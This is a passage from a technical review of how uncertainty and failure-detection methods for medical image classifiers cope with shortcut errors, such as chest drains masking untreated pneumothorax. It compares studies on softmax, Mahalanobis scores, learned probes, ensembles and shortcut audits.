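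On everyday photographs under many kinds of distribution shift, CANARY matched or improved on maximum softmax in 382 of 385 comparisons. The gains were small where softmax already ranked errors well, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of failure AUROC for two versions of the same vision transformer. CANARY could catch an untreated pneumothorax only if the network represented the edge of the lung in the remaining directions. Nobody has tested it on shortcut errors in medical images.

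*SpatialUQ* (2026) tested 14 scorers on 25,596 chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14. It counted an image as a failure if its Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, was among the worst 25%. Mahalanobis distance detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.536 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.378 for low confidence.

That definition of failure selects confident errors more readily than hesitant ones, which may partly explain why low confidence predicted failure worse than chance. Three of the 14 scorers also gave every image the same value, so the chosen network may have been unusual. The failures probably include some untreated pneumothoraces, but the comparison does not report them separately.

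### A learned scorer can learn the same shortcut

Learned scorers need examples of shortcut errors. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) describes a direct way to use them. They collect the validation images that a classifier gets wrong, then continue its training with the added goal of spreading probability evenly over all classes for those images. Maximum softmax should then be low for similar errors.

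The theory behind the method requires that future errors resemble the collected ones, that right and wrong cases do not overlap, and that the labels are correct. Shortcut errors make each condition harder to meet. In the drain example, a validation set of 1,000 X-rays would contain only ten untreated pneumothoraces. If the classifier's features captured only the drain, those ten would have the same features as the 931 normal films without a drain, and lowering confidence for one group would lower it for the other. Wrong labels in collections such as ChestX-ray14 would also cause some correct predictions to be counted as errors.

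Choi and colleagues report that their method beat six others by 2.3% across four datasets with distribution shift, and beat an ensemble of five networks on three of those datasets. Their experiments include Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background acts as a shortcut for the type of bird. The results are encouraging for cases where the validation set contains enough shortcut errors, but the evidence on a known shortcut comes from bird photographs, not medical images.

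Kale and Bajwa's study includes a test of the same idea. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal features, to predict whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax. Qwen and HuatuoGPT answered "no" to every X-ray, so they were wrong exactly when a pneumothorax was present. For these two models, the probe is in effect a learned scorer, and its AUROC for detecting pneumothorax is also its failure AUROC.

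| Failure AUROC | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, ChestX-ray14 | 0.586 | 0.641 |
| Probe, ChestX-ray14 | 0.545 | 0.613 |
| Probe, ChestX-ray14, only pneumothoraces without a drain | 0.421 | 0.411 |
| Probe, SIIM-ACR | 0.716 | 0.746 |

On ChestX-ray14, the probe was no better than maximum softmax. When Kale and Bajwa counted only the pneumothoraces without a drain, the probe's AUROC fell below chance. This suggests that the probe had learned to rely on the drain, so it would have missed the patients for whom a second check matters most. The evidence is limited, because this group had only 92 X-rays and a model had labelled which X-rays showed a drain. Removing the feature direction that best indicated a drain changed the probe's results by at most 0.067, which suggests that the drain was only part of the problem.

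The better results on SIIM-ACR suggest that the models encode some signs of a pneumothorax that they do not use in their answers. A scorer trained on accurate labels could use these signs. But a radiologist's outline shows only that a pneumothorax is present. The same image may also contain a drain, so these results do not show that the probe would work for untreated patients.

### A missing benchmark

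Answering this question would require a medical benchmark that labels the shortcut in each test image and compares several scorers on the errors those shortcuts cause. A search of preprints found none, but one may exist because the search did not include PubMed or the wider web.

The CheXpert experiment with support devices comes closest to answering this question in medicine, but it compared only maximum softmax and dropout. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scorers but evaluated them on all the errors in a dataset together. A scorer could therefore do well on their benchmark by catching ambiguous cases while missing every shortcut error.

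Much of the material for a better test already exists. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues have released drain labels for a set of CheXpert images with pneumothorax. Researchers could add images that show a drain but no pneumothorax, run the scorers on all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax, and report the silent failures in each.

### Finding the errors without relying on confidence

A hospital that suspects a particular shortcut can test for it by labelling the cue in a few hundred images. This does not always require a specialist. In the study by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled the drains, then discussed or discarded the images on which they disagreed. If 20% of 300 untreated pneumothoraces were silent failures, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to show a serious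 problem.

Another test is to change the cue and see whether the prediction changes. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite a study in which adding skin markings to photographs of lesions could reverse a classifier's output. Similarly, covering the drain on an X-ray of a healthy lung could expose a false alarm. This test can show that the classifier relies on drains, but it cannot identify the patients with an untreated pneumothorax whom the classifier misses, because their X-rays have no drain to cover.

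People cannot see some cues, such as the traces of a patient's sex in a brain scan. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit called OSCAR for these cases. It compares the classifier with one trained on balanced data and with a network that predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex. For each network, OSCAR ranks image regions by their influence on the output. If the classifier's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced classifier's ranking is, the classifier may be using sex as a shortcut.

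Achara and colleagues applied OSCAR to chest X-rays and brain MRI, and found that reducing the influence of the suspect regions could narrow the gap for the worst-performing group. The audit requires a label for the attribute, and it assesses the classifier as a whole, so it cannot identify which individual predictions a clinician should check.

Deliberately diverse ensembles could catch errors caused by shortcuts. Wimmer and colleagues mention methods that penalise members for being too similar or train them with images from outside the usual distribution. Suppose one member relies on the presence of a chest drain and gives an untreated pneumothorax a probability of 0.01, while another relies on the edge of the lung and gives it 0.90. The average is 0.455, so the ensemble still predicts "no pneumothorax", but its confidence is only 0.545 and the case goes to a clinician.

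This works only if training can separate the two cues, which requires images where they conflict or a penalty that happens to push one member towards the disease. A penalty could also push a member towards another shortcut, such as the patient's position. The members would then disagree more often, and the ensemble would refer more patients without catching the untreated pneumothorax.
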